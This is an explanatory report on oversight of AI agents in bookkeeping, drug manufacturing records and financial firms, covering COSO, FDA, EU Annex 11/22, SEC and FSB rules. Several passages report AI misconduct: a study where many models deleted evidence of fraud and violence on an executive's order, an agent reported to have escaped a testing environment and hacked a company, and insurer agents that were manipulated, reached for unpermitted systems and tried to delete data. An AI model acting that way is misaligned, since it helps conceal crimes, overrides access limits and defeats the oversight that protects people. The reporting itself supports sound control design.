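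A language model's output is probabilistic, so one correct result is weak evidence that later results will be correct. The model's behaviour can also change when the vendor releases a new version, even if the customer changed nothing. COSO therefore treats models, prompts and thresholds as settings under change control, and it calls for a new risk assessment before a significant change, including one made by the vendor, affects operations.

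If an agent changes models mid-quarter, an auditor's sample may include too few later entries to reveal a decline in accuracy. Suppose the agent drafted 400 accruals in the quarter and the auditor repeats the agent's invoice search for 25 of them. If the search fails one time in ten, the chance that all 25 are correct is 0.9²⁵, or about 7%, so a sample with no errors is fairly strong evidence that the failure rate is lower than that. Now suppose the agent switched to a new model for the last 100 accruals, in the busiest part of the quarter. Only about six of the 25 sampled accruals would come from after the change. If the new model's search fails one time in ten, the chance that all six are correct is 0.9⁶, or about 53%.

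The auditor will ask which model version prepared each entry, who approved the change, what tests the company ran and whether it could restore the old version. The manufacturer might keep one model version until the quarter closes. It might also compare the old and new versions on the previous quarter's accruals, and check extra entries by hand after the switch. In one of COSO's cases, a supplier's update to text-recognition software made an agent worse at reading scanned contracts. Quarterly monitoring caught the problem, and the legal team restored the old version within 24 hours.

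COSO distinguishes between relying on an AI system and repeating its work, so the model version matters much less if the manager does the search herself. This takes more of her time but lets the company change models with less testing.

### COSO's guidance on generative AI

Most of the detailed advice on these questions comes from COSO's guidance on generative AI, published on 23 February 2026. The guidance has no legal force. COSO describes it as general information, not accounting or legal advice, and Deloitte recommends treating it as an extension of COSO's 2013 framework, "not as a prescriptive rulebook". The 2013 framework has more weight because SEC rules require management to use a recognised framework and most companies choose that one. The new guidance applies the framework's 17 principles to generative AI. An auditor could not fault a company merely for ignoring one of the guidance's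 examples, but could ask how else the company meets the underlying principle.

The framework has five components. The control environment covers who is responsible and whether they are competent. Risk assessment identifies what could go wrong, and control activities are the checks against it. Information and communication covers the records and messages people need, and monitoring tests whether the components still work.

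COSO divides the uses of generative AI into eight capability types:

- extracting data from documents
- transforming and combining data
- processing and reconciling transactions
- carrying out multi-step tasks autonomously
- making forecasts and judgements
- monitoring for anomalies
- retrieving and summarising knowledge
- working with people through chat

The accrual agent falls under at least four of these categories. It extracts hours from timesheets, combines them with contract data, estimates a cost and prepares a transaction. An agent that also chose the reviewer and followed up with her for an answer would be carrying out a workflow too.

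COSO's central rule is to treat an AI output as a claim that needs validation. The agent's $1.2 million is really a set of claims about the hours worked, the rate and the bills already received, and the manager's three checks test them one by one. The amount of human checking should match the risk. For the two types closest to bookkeeping, COSO sets out these control expectations:

| Component | Transaction processing | Autonomous tasks |
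|---|---|---|
| Control environment | Define who may post, by role. Separate configuration from review. | Name a steward for each workflow. Define who approves changes to it. |
| Risk assessment | Consider the size of automated transactions and fraud through altered settings. | Test unusual cases. Look for conflicts of duties that the agent creates. |
| Control activities | Use tested confidence thresholds, send exceptions to people, lock settings and repeat some reconciliations by hand. | Simulate changes before they go live. Require several approvals. Show users why the agent chose a route. |
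| Information and communication | Keep a full audit trail of unattended postings and the reason for each override. | Tell affected staff about changes. Give them a way to dispute a routing decision. |
| Monitoring | Track errors, reversals and the exception queue. Review stability after changes. | Audit where the agent sent work. Study overrides and escalations. |

The guidance calls these minimum expectations but describes the examples in the same appendix as illustrative. The expectations are most useful as questions for a company to answer about its own agent. The entry on conflicts of duties matters because a workflow agent can break a rule that people follow. In COSO's illustration, an agent sent audit papers to a junior employee because someone had filled in an expertise field incorrectly, and the process owner added a second check for high-risk papers.

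COSO also expects what counts as a control failure to change. It suggests that companies will set tolerances for several measures, such as accuracy and data leakage, instead of judging a system by a single pass-or-fail test. This suits thousands of small transactions better than a large accrual, because a system with 98% accuracy could still get the $1.2 million entry wrong.

### How well agents keep books

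The case for close review depends on how often agents get entries wrong, and recent tests give conflicting results because their tasks are very different. In July 2026, *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 month-end tasks at ten invented companies. The test comes from Mercor, which builds evaluations for AI developers, and Ramp, which sells finance software. Accountants wrote the tasks and an average of about 14 pass-or-fail criteria for each. Another model graded the work, and its grades matched those of expert graders on 97% of criteria.

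The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria. Its lowest score was 51.0%, on schedules and accruals, the hardest category for almost every model. Each model attempted every task eight times. No model got more than 21.5% of the tasks completely right even once, and none got more than 2.6% right all eight times. These results show why testing an agent on one example is not enough.

The researchers classified 74 poor results from the three best models and found no failures in using the software. Reasoning errors accounted for 59% to 79% of each model's failures. In one case, Claude Fable 5 released $15,000 that a donor had restricted because it mistook a programme director's report for the donor's written permission.

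Those scores are a poor guide to current performance. The researchers chose tasks on which three earlier models did badly, so ordinary bookkeeping should be easier, and newer models have since outperformed the ones they tested. In October, *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026), also from Mercor, reported a test on four simplified tasks from the same collection. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% in all 20 attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. Twelve licensed accountants, with an average of five and a half years' experience, scored about 37% on average, and most of their attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours.

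The accountants had no colleagues to ask and did not know the companies, and the tasks contained traps in which one overlooked number could ruin a score. The task writers had expected a junior accountant to score only 30%. Even so, the result casts doubt on the idea that a person should check every figure, because on detailed, well-defined work a reviewer may now be less accurate than the agent she reviews. Checking a draft is easier than producing one, but the manager in the example probably adds more by phoning the engineer than by repeating the multiplication.

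*The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026), published by the accounting software seller DualEntry, tests models on 101 short tasks, such as spreading a $12,000 insurance premium over twelve months. It includes models from the autumn, and they save drafts in a test company. Gemini 4 Argon, which shares first place, passed 91.1% of tasks in at least two of three attempts and 86.1% in all three. It passed 83.3% of the twelve month-end tasks, one fewer task than Kimi K3, which passed 91.7%. A pass requires a score of only 0.8 out of 1, so some passing drafts may still contain errors. Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* reported a best score of 77.3% from an earlier DualEntry test, but that result is out of date.

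Bookkeeping over many months is a different problem because an error in one month carries into the next. AccountingBench, a 2025 test by the start-up Penrose, used a year of a real business's books. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* describes the test and concludes that popular models were unsuited to accurate accounting. That conclusion is too old to apply to today's models, but the newer tests do not replace it, because *APEX-Accounting* freezes each company at one month-end and DualEntry restores its test company before each run.

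The tests also weaken COSO's suggestion to validate an output by comparing independent models. On a task about a new tenant, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both reported the area of one lease as the total for the whole company. On a factory-cost task, GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark 1.1 made the same error as each other, from the same source. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between a model and a document from outside the company.

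### Agents told to delete evidence

An accurate agent could still follow a dishonest instruction. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) tested this in January 2026 with 16 models in a simulated cryptocurrency firm. Each model had instructions to monitor staff messages, protect the firm's profits and obey its chief executive, and it was allowed to delete messages. The model read that an employee had found evidence of fraud and planned to tell federal authorities. The employee then wrote that he was bleeding in the basement. The chief executive told the model that he had dealt with the employee "permanently" and asked it to delete the employee's messages.

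Rivasseau ran the scenario ten times with each model and classified the 160 responses by hand. The model deleted evidence in 105 of them (66%), and in 85 of those it explicitly reasoned about the fraud or violence first. Seven models deleted evidence every time, including GPT-4.1, Grok 3 and Mistral Large. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 never did. GPT-5.2 also tried to get help for the employee in all ten runs. Newer models were not always safer, since Gemini 3 Pro deleted evidence in nine of ten runs.

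The experiment used one prompt, which pushed hard towards obedience, and some models may have recognised that they were being tested. The models worked with messages and had no ledger. Developers have since released stronger models than those in the study, so its percentages do not describe current models. The wide differences between models still matter to a company that replaces the model behind its agent, because a new model chosen for its accuracy could also respond differently to an illegal order. Tests before the switch should include such an order as well as ordinary accruals.

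In a real company, an executive who gave that order intending to obstruct a federal investigation could face prosecution under section 802, whether or not the agent obeyed. Access rights protect the company better than the model's judgement does. The manufacturer's accrual agent has no permission to delete or change posted entries, so it could not carry out such an order in the ledger. Its log would keep the instruction and the failed attempt, provided the executive could not alter the log.

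## AI-written drug manufacturing records

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act lets a listed company decide whether a second person must approve a journal entry, but US drug manufacturers have much less freedom. Federal manufacturing rules list the documents and production steps that need a second person, and they name the department that must approve the most important ones. In April 2026 the FDA applied these rules to documents that AI software had written.

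### The Purolea warning letter

Purolea Cosmetics Lab made homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, including products for shingles and genital herpes. The FDA inspected the plant from 28 to 30 October 2025 and issued a warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), on 2 April.

The company told the investigators that it used AI agents to help comply with FDA regulations. The agents wrote the company's specifications (the limits a drug has to meet), procedures, and master production records (the templates for each batch's record). The company did not review these documents to make sure they were accurate and met the manufacturing rules.

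The investigators also found that Purolea had sold drugs without process validation, which means gathering evidence that a process reliably makes a product within its specifications. According to the FDA's letter, the company's owner said she had not known about the requirement because the AI agent never told her.

The FDA blacked out details in the letter that might identify the software. It uses the term "AI agents" but describes only drafting and advice, and gives no indication that the software changed a record or ran equipment by itself.

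The letter cites sections of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which contains the FDA's rules. Several concern the quality unit, the person or department with authority to approve or reject a manufacturer's materials, procedures and finished drugs.

| Section | What it requires | What the FDA found at Purolea |
|---|---|---|
| 211.22(c) | The quality unit approves or rejects specifications and procedures that affect the drug | The company did not review the documents that AI had written |
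| 211.22(a) | The quality unit has authority to review production records for errors | The unit did not make sure that anyone reviewed batch records before release |
| 211.22(d) | The quality unit has written procedures and follows them | The unit did not make sure that procedures existed or that staff followed them |
| 211.100 | The manufacturer has written production and process controls, which the quality unit approves | Controls were inadequate, and the company sold drugs without process validation |
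| 211.84(d) | The manufacturer tests its ingredients | The company relied on suppliers' certificates without checking their reliability |
| 211.165(b) | The manufacturer tests batches for harmful microorganisms where necessary | The company released drugs without these tests |

Purolea had already stopped production. If it resumes and uses AI for work that the manufacturing rules cover, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". The company must also notify the FDA before it resumes, and the agency advises it to hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation. Some of its drugs were still on sale and within their expiry dates, so the FDA asked how the company would show that those drugs met their specifications.

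Purolea would probably have received a warning letter even if it had not used AI. The investigators saw insects, filth and leaves inside the plant, and a loading door that opened the manufacturing area directly to the outside. The FDA also classed the shingles and herpes products as unapproved new drugs. Purolea did not test its ingredients or review its batch records, so we can learn little from its case about how AI-written documents perform in a competent company.

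The letter also gives no example of a false statement in an AI-written document. Kalie Richardson, a lawyer interviewed in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), thought the FDA objected because nobody had reviewed the documents and they were "completely inaccurate", not because AI had drafted them. The letter supports her on the missing review but does not assess the documents' accuracy in detail.

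A second approval might not have caught the missing validation. The owner did not know that the law required validation, so she could have read every AI-written page carefully and still approved procedures that left it out. A review by the quality unit helps only if the reviewer knows what a complete set of documents contains.

### Where the rules require a second person

The US manufacturing rules apply the idea behind segregation of duties to physical work, mainly to catch mistakes. When staff weigh out an ingredient, a second person examines each container to confirm that the quality unit has released the ingredient, the weight matches the batch record and the label is correct. One person then adds the ingredient to the batch and another verifies it. The batch record must name the people who performed each significant step and those who supervised or checked it.

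Section 211.186 sets a stricter rule for master production records. One person must prepare, date and sign the record, and a second person must independently check, date and sign it. The quality unit must also review and approve production procedures. If an AI assistant drafts the record, someone must still sign as its preparer and take responsibility for the content, and a different person must do the independent check. A company that lets one employee generate and approve a master record breaks this rule even if the text has no errors.

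If a machine weighs an ingredient or adds it to the batch, the rules allow one person to verify the step instead of requiring two people to share it. The manufacturer must test and maintain the equipment under a written programme. This exception for automated equipment covers particular steps, such as weighing and calculating yields, but not writing the master record.

It is less clear how much checking the FDA expects of AI output. The National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) reproduces remarks by Michael Davis, acting director of the FDA's drug centre, that went further than the letter. He said that an "expert" from the quality unit must clear any AI output or recommendation before the company acts on it, and that the FDA would treat over-reliance on AI as a violation.

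In the article, lawyers at the firm Epstein Becker Green ask how much review this means in practice. If more reliable tools required less review, companies would have a reason to build better ones. The lawyers argue that without guidance, quality staff have little reason to cut back on review, because the FDA could hold them responsible for any violation.

An older rule on computers, section 211.68, requires manufacturers to check the data going into and coming out of a computer system, with the extent and frequency of the checks based on the system's complexity and reliability. A company with a well-tested tool could argue that this allows it to check only a sample of the data. The argument is weaker for specifications and procedures than for routine calculations, because section 211.22(c) requires the quality unit to approve every specification and procedure, regardless of how the company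 drafted it.

A warning letter is not a regulation and binds only the company that receives it. The law has long required the quality unit to approve specifications and procedures. The duty to clear "any output" of an AI agent is the FDA's broader reading of the general requirement to follow good manufacturing practice, though other manufacturers would be unwise to ignore that reading.

### Part 11 and Europe's draft Annex 11

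The manufacturing rules determine which records a company keeps and who approves them. Part 11 of the same title, which the FDA published in 1997, sets conditions for keeping and signing those records electronically. It requires a secure, computer-generated audit trail that records the date and time of each entry, change and deletion by an operator. A change may not hide the earlier value, and the company must keep the trail for at least as long as the record. For batch records, that generally means at least a year after the drug's expiry date.

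An electronic signature must belong to one individual, so an AI agent cannot sign. The signature must show the signer's name, the date and time, and its meaning, such as "reviewed" or "approved". The software must link the signature to its record so that nobody can copy it to another record by ordinary means.

The FDA enforces Part 11 less strictly than it is written. In 2003 guidance, the agency said it did not intend to enforce several Part 11 provisions in the usual way, including the specific audit trail requirement, while it re-examined the rule. Manufacturers still had to keep the records that the manufacturing rules require. Part 11 does not require anyone to record the reason for a change.

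In July 2025 the European Commission consulted on three documents in its guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP): a revised chapter on documentation, a revised Annex 11 on computer systems and a new Annex 22 on AI. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international network of medicines inspectorates, drafted them together, according to the Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*.

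The existing 2011 version of Annex 11 asks companies to consider an audit trail according to risk. The 2025 draft makes the trail mandatory for systems that control processes or manage data, according to the consultancy ProPharma's *Annex 11 2011 Version vs. Annex 11 2025 Draft Version*. The draft, PIC/S's *Annex 11*, also requires the software to keep the trail switched on and locked, and to ask for a reason whenever a user changes a value. Companies may use other methods if they can show that these give at least the same level of control.

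### A signed correction, step by step

Suppose an operator called Novak weighs out 12.50 kg of the active ingredient for a batch of tablets but types 15.20 kg into the batch record. Her colleague Lind checks the container and signs without noticing the error. An hour later, Novak sees that the record does not match the scale's printout. A record that followed Part 11 and the European draft would then look like this:

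| Time | Person and role | Entry in the record |
|---|---|---|
| 09:12 | Novak, operator | Weight: 15.20 kg |
| 09:14 | Lind, second operator | Signature: "weight checked" |
| 10:31 | Novak, operator | Weight changed from 15.20 kg to 12.50 kg. Reason: "Digits swapped, see scale printout". Record now appears unsigned |
| 10:40 | Lind, second operator | New signature: "weight checked", for 12.50 kg |
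| 16:05 | Moreau, quality unit | Signature: "batch record and audit trail reviewed" |

1. **Login.** Novak opens the record under her own account. The European draft treats any shared account that can change data as a violation of data integrity.
2. **Change.** She enters 12.50 kg, and the software keeps 15.20 kg visible beside it, as Part 11 requires. It logs her name, her role, both values and the time at the moment she makes the change, not at the end of the shift.
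3. **Reason.** The software asks why she is changing the weight. Her answer points to the printout, which someone else can check. "Correction" alone would tell a reviewer nothing.
4. **Lapsed signature.** Lind signed for 15.20 kg, so his signature cannot cover the new figure. Under the draft, software must either lock a signed record or show it as unsigned after a change.
5. **Second check.** Lind compares the new figure with the printout. He then enters his username and password again, because the draft does not accept his earlier login as proof that he is the one signing.
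6. **Quality review.** Moreau took no part in the weighing. He reviews the batch record before the company releases the batch, which US rules require, and he examines the audit trail. The draft requires this examination before release unless the company can justify the risk of finding an unwarranted change later. He should also ask why Lind's first check missed the error.

The correction is legitimate only because the printout shows 12.50 kg. If it showed 15.20 kg, the batch would contain too much of the ingredient, and changing the figure would conceal a manufacturing error. The company would have to record the error and investigate the batch.

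The European draft does not fit an AI agent that makes the correction itself. Its audit trail clause covers "manual user interactions", and under the draft, every user should have a "personal" account. Part 11 also refers to operators' entries and actions. A company could stay within both texts by having the agent compare printouts with records and propose the change under its own identity. Novak would then open the printout, accept the change and give the reason, and Lind would sign again. The history would show the agent's part without treating it as a person who can vouch for a weight.

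### Which AI models Annex 22 would allow

PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* covers AI models that learn from data and have critical uses, which are those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It accepts only static, deterministic models for these uses. A static model does not keep learning after the manufacturer starts using it, and a deterministic model always gives the same output for the same input. An image classifier with fixed settings that rejects cracked tablets can meet both conditions.

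A large language model usually fails the second condition, because it chooses each next word partly by chance. The draft states that generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". For non-critical work, such as a first draft of training material, a qualified person must take responsibility for checking that the output suits its purpose.

Purolea's use of AI would probably have broken this rule. A specification helps determine which batches a company may sell, so it directly affects product quality. The FDA would allow a company to draft one with AI if the quality unit cleared the result, while the European draft advises against using generative AI for such work at all. A manufacturer could reply that a draft has no direct impact until a person approves it, and the annex does not define when drafting counts as critical use.

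Annex 22 requires organisations to test the models it allows before using them. An expert in the process defines the model's task and the range of inputs it will receive, and sets the pass mark before testing starts. The pass mark must be at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces. If human inspectors reject 92 of every 100 cracked tablets, a model that rejects 90 fails. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) points out that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the people they want to replace, so this clause obliges them to measure it first.

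The draft also asks manufacturers to divide the test data into relevant subgroups, for example by site, because an average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a company tests a model on 1,000 reports of production problems, 950 from a sterile plant and 50 from a packaging plant. If the model classifies 98% of the sterile plant's reports correctly but only 40% of the packaging plant's, its overall accuracy is still 95.1%.

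Compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool proposed a risk level for each production problem in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. The client's quality team approved the proposals one at a time. A later review found that the tool had rated every problem at one site low or medium, although some should have been high. The tool had been trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site, but this site did packaging. If a report contained none of the words the tool associated with risk, such as "sterile", the tool rated the problem medium at most.

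Each proposal had seemed reasonable to the person who approved it, and Bhandari and the client noticed the pattern only when they compared several months of results by site. The company now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site missing from its training data. This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, so it cannot show how common the problem is. Approving outputs one at a time is poorly suited to catching this kind of error, but periodically comparing results by site takes little effort.

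Annex 22 allows a manufacturer to test a model less if the model only advises a person who reviews its output. The manufacturer must then define that person's responsibility, keep records of the reviews, and monitor the person's training and consistency as it would for any other manual process. If the work is critical and the model was lightly tested, the person may have to check every output. Bhandari regards the monitoring as the harder part, because most teams have far more practice at testing software than at showing that a person reviews consistently.

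### Objections from industry

EMA received about 1,300 comments on Annex 22, according to Bhandari. Its drafting group sorted about 2,900 comments on Annex 11, according to *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026), a report from an industry conference in April. A major theme of the Annex 22 comments was that the guidance should not ban a technology such as large language models outright. Many respondents wanted the limits to depend on the importance of the task, the intended use, and the controls and oversight in place.

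Some of the objections to the draft of Annex 11 were about its structure. The ISPE (2025), an association of pharmaceutical engineers, asked for separate guidance on computer systems because it found that the draft covered subjects from across the GMP guide.

Drapeau makes the most detailed case about Annex 22. He argues that random variation in output is not a good enough reason to exclude a model, because drug makers have always controlled processes that vary, including biological tests and the work of their own staff. A company could in principle remove most of the variation by setting a language model to always choose the most probable word, but the model could still repeat the same wrong answer.

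He sees greater difficulty in other clauses of the draft. Annex 22 requires proof that nobody used the test data to train the model, but a manufacturer that rents a model trained on much of the public web cannot inspect the training data. The draft also suggests that a model should mark a case "undecided" when its confidence is low. But a language model's word probabilities do not measure whether a statement is true, so the model may give a false answer without marking it "undecided". Vendor updates also complicate change control, as they do for accounting agents.

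These points support keeping language models away from critical decisions more than Drapeau's criticism of the ban might suggest. He proposes testing the person and the software together. A company would qualify each reviewer to use one version of one system for one defined task, and would repeat the test if any of these changed. The test would include planted errors, such as an invented reference or an altered fact, which the reviewer would have to find under realistic time pressure. This is much more demanding than requiring a signature, though Drapeau concedes that reviewers still have to catch mistakes they may be unable to see in a finished document.

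His article also notes that Annex 22 never mentions agents. An agent built on a language model would fall under the exclusion because of the model inside it. The draft has no rules for the chain of actions an agent might take, such as opening a batch record, comparing it with laboratory results and preparing it for release.

### The regulators' response and the position in December 2026

EMA is reconsidering the exclusion in response to the objections. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs its group of manufacturing inspectors, told O'Connell (2026), in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, that the drafting group would decide whether the text could move away from distinguishing between deterministic and probabilistic models. The alternative would be to consider a model's impact on product quality and patient safety, and how a manufacturer could reduce the risks.

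EMA then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. The announcement, EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026), lists the questions it put to AI experts about guardrails, which are technical limits that prevent, detect or contain bad outputs. EMA asked how reliably guardrails stop invented data, how they can remain effective when the underlying model changes, and what human oversight a manufacturer would still need with them in place. It also asked whether some critical decisions are unsuitable for generative AI whatever the guardrails and oversight. The questions suggest that EMA is considering conditional permission for some uses and a continued ban for others, but it has not committed to either.

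Annex 22 was still a consultation draft on 4 November 2026, when Bhandari's article appeared. Under EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026), the group is due to give the Commission final texts of Annex 11, Annex 22 and the documentation chapter in the last quarter of 2026. The group scheduled its final meeting of the year for 25 and 26 November. The Commission must then adopt and publish the texts, so manufacturers are unlikely to have to follow them before 2027.

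For now, the 2011 version of Annex 11 applies in the European Union, and the EU's GMP guidelines contain no separate annex on AI. No express ban therefore stops a European manufacturer from using a language model to draft batch documents, but the manufacturer must show that its computer systems are fit for their purpose. It would also take a commercial risk by building a critical process around a model that the final annex may exclude. In the United States, Part 11 and the quality unit's duties already apply, and a manufacturer that exports to Europe must satisfy both sets of rules.

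## AI agents at banks and brokers

Financial regulators have mostly let firms choose which kinds of AI model to use, whereas European drug inspectors have proposed limits on the kinds a manufacturer may use. The financial regulators' binding rules on records and supervision predate AI agents, and nearly everything they have published about agents is advice.

Financial firms are adopting AI agents quickly. TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026) cites a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in which 52% of respondents from the financial sector reported using agents, though more than half of those were only running pilots. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) describes a survey that the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published in October 2026. Of the 105 firms that completed it in full, 80% had deployed agents,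 mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out.

### What US brokers must keep

SEC Rule 17a-4, issued under the Securities Exchange Act, specifies which records American brokers and dealers must keep, for how long and in what form. They must keep ledgers for six years, and business communications and order records for three. The list in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) also includes trial balances, financial statements, internal audit working papers and sales scripts. Firms must also keep any approvals of their communications.

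The SEC enforces this rule. In December 2021, J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay the SEC $125 million because staff had discussed business in personal messages that the firm did not keep. A message an AI agent sends to a customer is a business communication like any other. It is less clear whether an employee's instruction to an agent counts. The rule covers internal communications about the business, but it was written with messages between people in mind. A cautious firm would keep the instructions, since they are often the only evidence of what the employee wanted.

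Until 2023, a broker that stored these records electronically had to use a format that nobody could overwrite or erase, known as "write once, read many" (WORM). The SEC now also allows a system with an audit trail, provided that the system can recreate the original record after someone changes or deletes it. The compliance date was 3 May 2023.

The audit trail must show every change and deletion, the date and time of each action that created, changed or deleted the record, and, "if applicable", the individual who took the action. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that supervises brokers, summarises the other conditions in a chart, *Exchange Act Rule 17a-4 Amendments* (2022). According to the chart, the system must automatically verify that its storage processes are complete and accurate, and a firm can apparently use the audit trail for some records and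 write-once, read-many (WORM) storage for others.

Suppose a broker's file on a retired customer lists her investment objective as "income". On 3 March she mentions on the phone that her son invests for growth. An AI agent that summarises the call misunderstands her and changes the objective to "growth". A year later she complains that her adviser sold her a volatile fund.

If the broker uses WORM storage, the old version of the file still exists, because the agent could only add a new one. With the audit-trail option, the working database may contain only "growth", but the system must be able to rebuild the file as it stood on 2 March and show when the objective changed. If an employee then deleted the whole file, the system would still have to be able to restore both versions until the retention period ended.

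Either storage method under Rule 17a-4 would help the customer prove her case, but neither would have stopped the agent, because the rule does not require anyone to approve the change. Rule 17a-3 offers some protection by requiring the broker to send a customer the updated record, generally within 30 days, when her investment objective changes. This notice works as a detective control only if she reads it.

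A broker could also argue that the words "if applicable" mean the trail needs no name at all, since no individual changed the objective. The Horizon case shows why leaving out the name would be a poor choice. A careful firm would log the agent under its own identity, along with the employee who set it to work and the recording of the call.

### FINRA's advice and FINRA's rules

FINRA's 2026 annual oversight report, published in December 2025, lists several risks of AI agents. They include agents that act without a person validating and approving the action, agents that go beyond what the user intended or had authority to do, and multi-step reasoning that makes an outcome hard to trace. The report creates no new duties, but it suggests that firms consider where to place a person in the process, how to track an agent's actions and decisions, and how to restrict what the agent can do.

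Some of FINRA's older rules require a person's involvement, whatever software the firm uses. Rule 3110 requires a registered principal, a manager who has passed a qualifying examination, to review the firm's securities transactions and record the review in writing. Firms can review transactions after they occur and concentrate on the riskier ones.

Rule 2210 is stricter because a principal must generally approve a retail communication before the firm uses it. A written message counts as a retail communication if it goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. The firm can therefore review an agent's answer to one customer's question about a bond fund after it is sent, but a principal must approve the same text before it goes to 26 customers in that period. The rule is harder to apply when an agent sends slightly different answers to thousands of customers, because the firm has to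 decide how similar answers must be to count as one communication.

### The Financial Stability Board's draft

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities and international standard setters. Its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a consultation draft of 10 June 2026, proposed twelve practices for banks, insurers and other financial firms. Four concern organisation-wide governance, and the other eight particular uses of AI.

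The tenth practice covers human oversight, which should suit the importance, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use. The FSB considers oversight meaningful only if the people responsible have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. Reviewers judged only on how many requests they clear have a reason to approve them all, so the FSB suggests performance measures that reward the quality of their decisions.

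The draft describes several forms of oversight. A person might approve every decision, which the FSB thinks could suit health insurance claims, where accuracy matters more than speed. Staff might take over from a customer service chatbot only when the software detects that a customer is frustrated. For highly autonomous agents, people might set limits, watch the overall effect and keep a "kill switch" to halt the system. The draft also mentions letting customers contest a result such as a refused loan. US lenders must already give reasons for refusing a loan.

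It then lists steps specific to agents. Firms can give each agent its own identifier and define which actions it may never take and which need a person's approval. If an agent handles financial transactions, especially with customers' money, a firm might require human approval or dual authorisation (approval by two people) above a certain value. The firm might also keep the agent out of the payment system altogether, so that a person has to carry out the payment.

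The proposed records go well beyond Rule 17a-4. For each autonomous decision, the log could include the agent's reasoning, the data and tools it used, the outcome, and the agent's assessment of its own success. The list of data and tools is the most reliable part because the software around the agent can record it independently, while the reasoning is only model output.

The FSB also wants firms to monitor the people who review agents' recommendations. If a reviewer approves every recommendation unchanged, the firm should investigate whether she is rubber-stamping. Frequent overrides may mean the agent is badly suited to its task. A firm needs a record of rejected and amended requests to detect either pattern.

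### What changed in the final version

The FSB published the final text on 15 October 2026, with stronger advice on agents. It now describes more intensive human oversight as critical in higher-risk uses and asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The FSB's reasons for the change were comments on the draft, growing interest among financial firms and the distinct risks of agents. Policymakers had also seen a series of incidents that year, including one in July in which an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

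The new advice on triggers is a modest change from the June draft, which already suggested approval for high-risk actions and for steps outside the agent's original scope, but only as one of many options. A firm that follows the final version decides in advance which conditions require approval. An auditor can then take the firm's list of triggers, select some of the agent's actions that met them, and check whether each was approved.

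The FSB also dropped its draft suggestion that firms adapt human resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The final text warns instead that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) also quotes the final text's point that an agent's actions and capabilities can change over time, especially when it gains new tools or receives new prompts.

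Comparing AI agents to employees has some merit, since a firm needs to give an agent equivalents of an employee's login, defined job and manager. The comparison fails where a control depends on motives. Segregation of duties works partly because a second employee would risk her job by joining a fraud. A second agent has no job to lose, and if both agents run on the same model, it may well accept a forged letter that deceived the first. A bank that treated two agents as two employees could therefore record an independent approval that no person had given.

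Employees gain new powers slowly, usually with a manager's knowledge. An agent given access to the payment system can immediately do things that earlier tests did not cover, so the firm has to review its triggers whenever somebody changes the agent's tools.

A firm can write triggers only for actions it has thought of. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case study in the final report about a large life insurance company. The insurer's tests showed that its agents could be manipulated and could try to reach systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. Access rights have to block such actions, since the firm is unlikely to have written triggers for them.

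### Britain and Singapore

The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, collects examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervision, industry contact and testing programmes for firms. The FCA wants human oversight to be meaningful, not a box-ticking exercise. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that some firms had deployed AI tools before settling who was responsible for them. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate problems or challenge decisions, and adding governance later left gaps in accountability. Some firms also lacked a formal process for testing, challenging and approving AI uses, which left gaps in documentation and auditability.

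These findings concern the decision to let an agent make payments at all, rather than a supervisor's approval of a single payment. Someone has to make that decision before the agent makes any payments. An auditor who finds a false payment that no one had to approve will next ask who allowed the agent to work without approval and what tests they relied on. According to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), the FCA will expect a firm to be able to explain who oversees its AI models day to day and who is ultimately accountable for them.

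The FCA plans to work with industry, other regulators and AI developers on a framework for agents in finance. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the framework will cover an agent's identity, the authority a person delegates to it, accountability and the execution of transactions. The regulator also says firms' incident reporting must cover significant AI failures and near misses. A large fraudulent payment that a supervisor stopped at the approval step could be a near miss, so a firm that deletes rejected requests may lose evidence it needs for its report. On 24 November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page of expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to offer agents in financial services.

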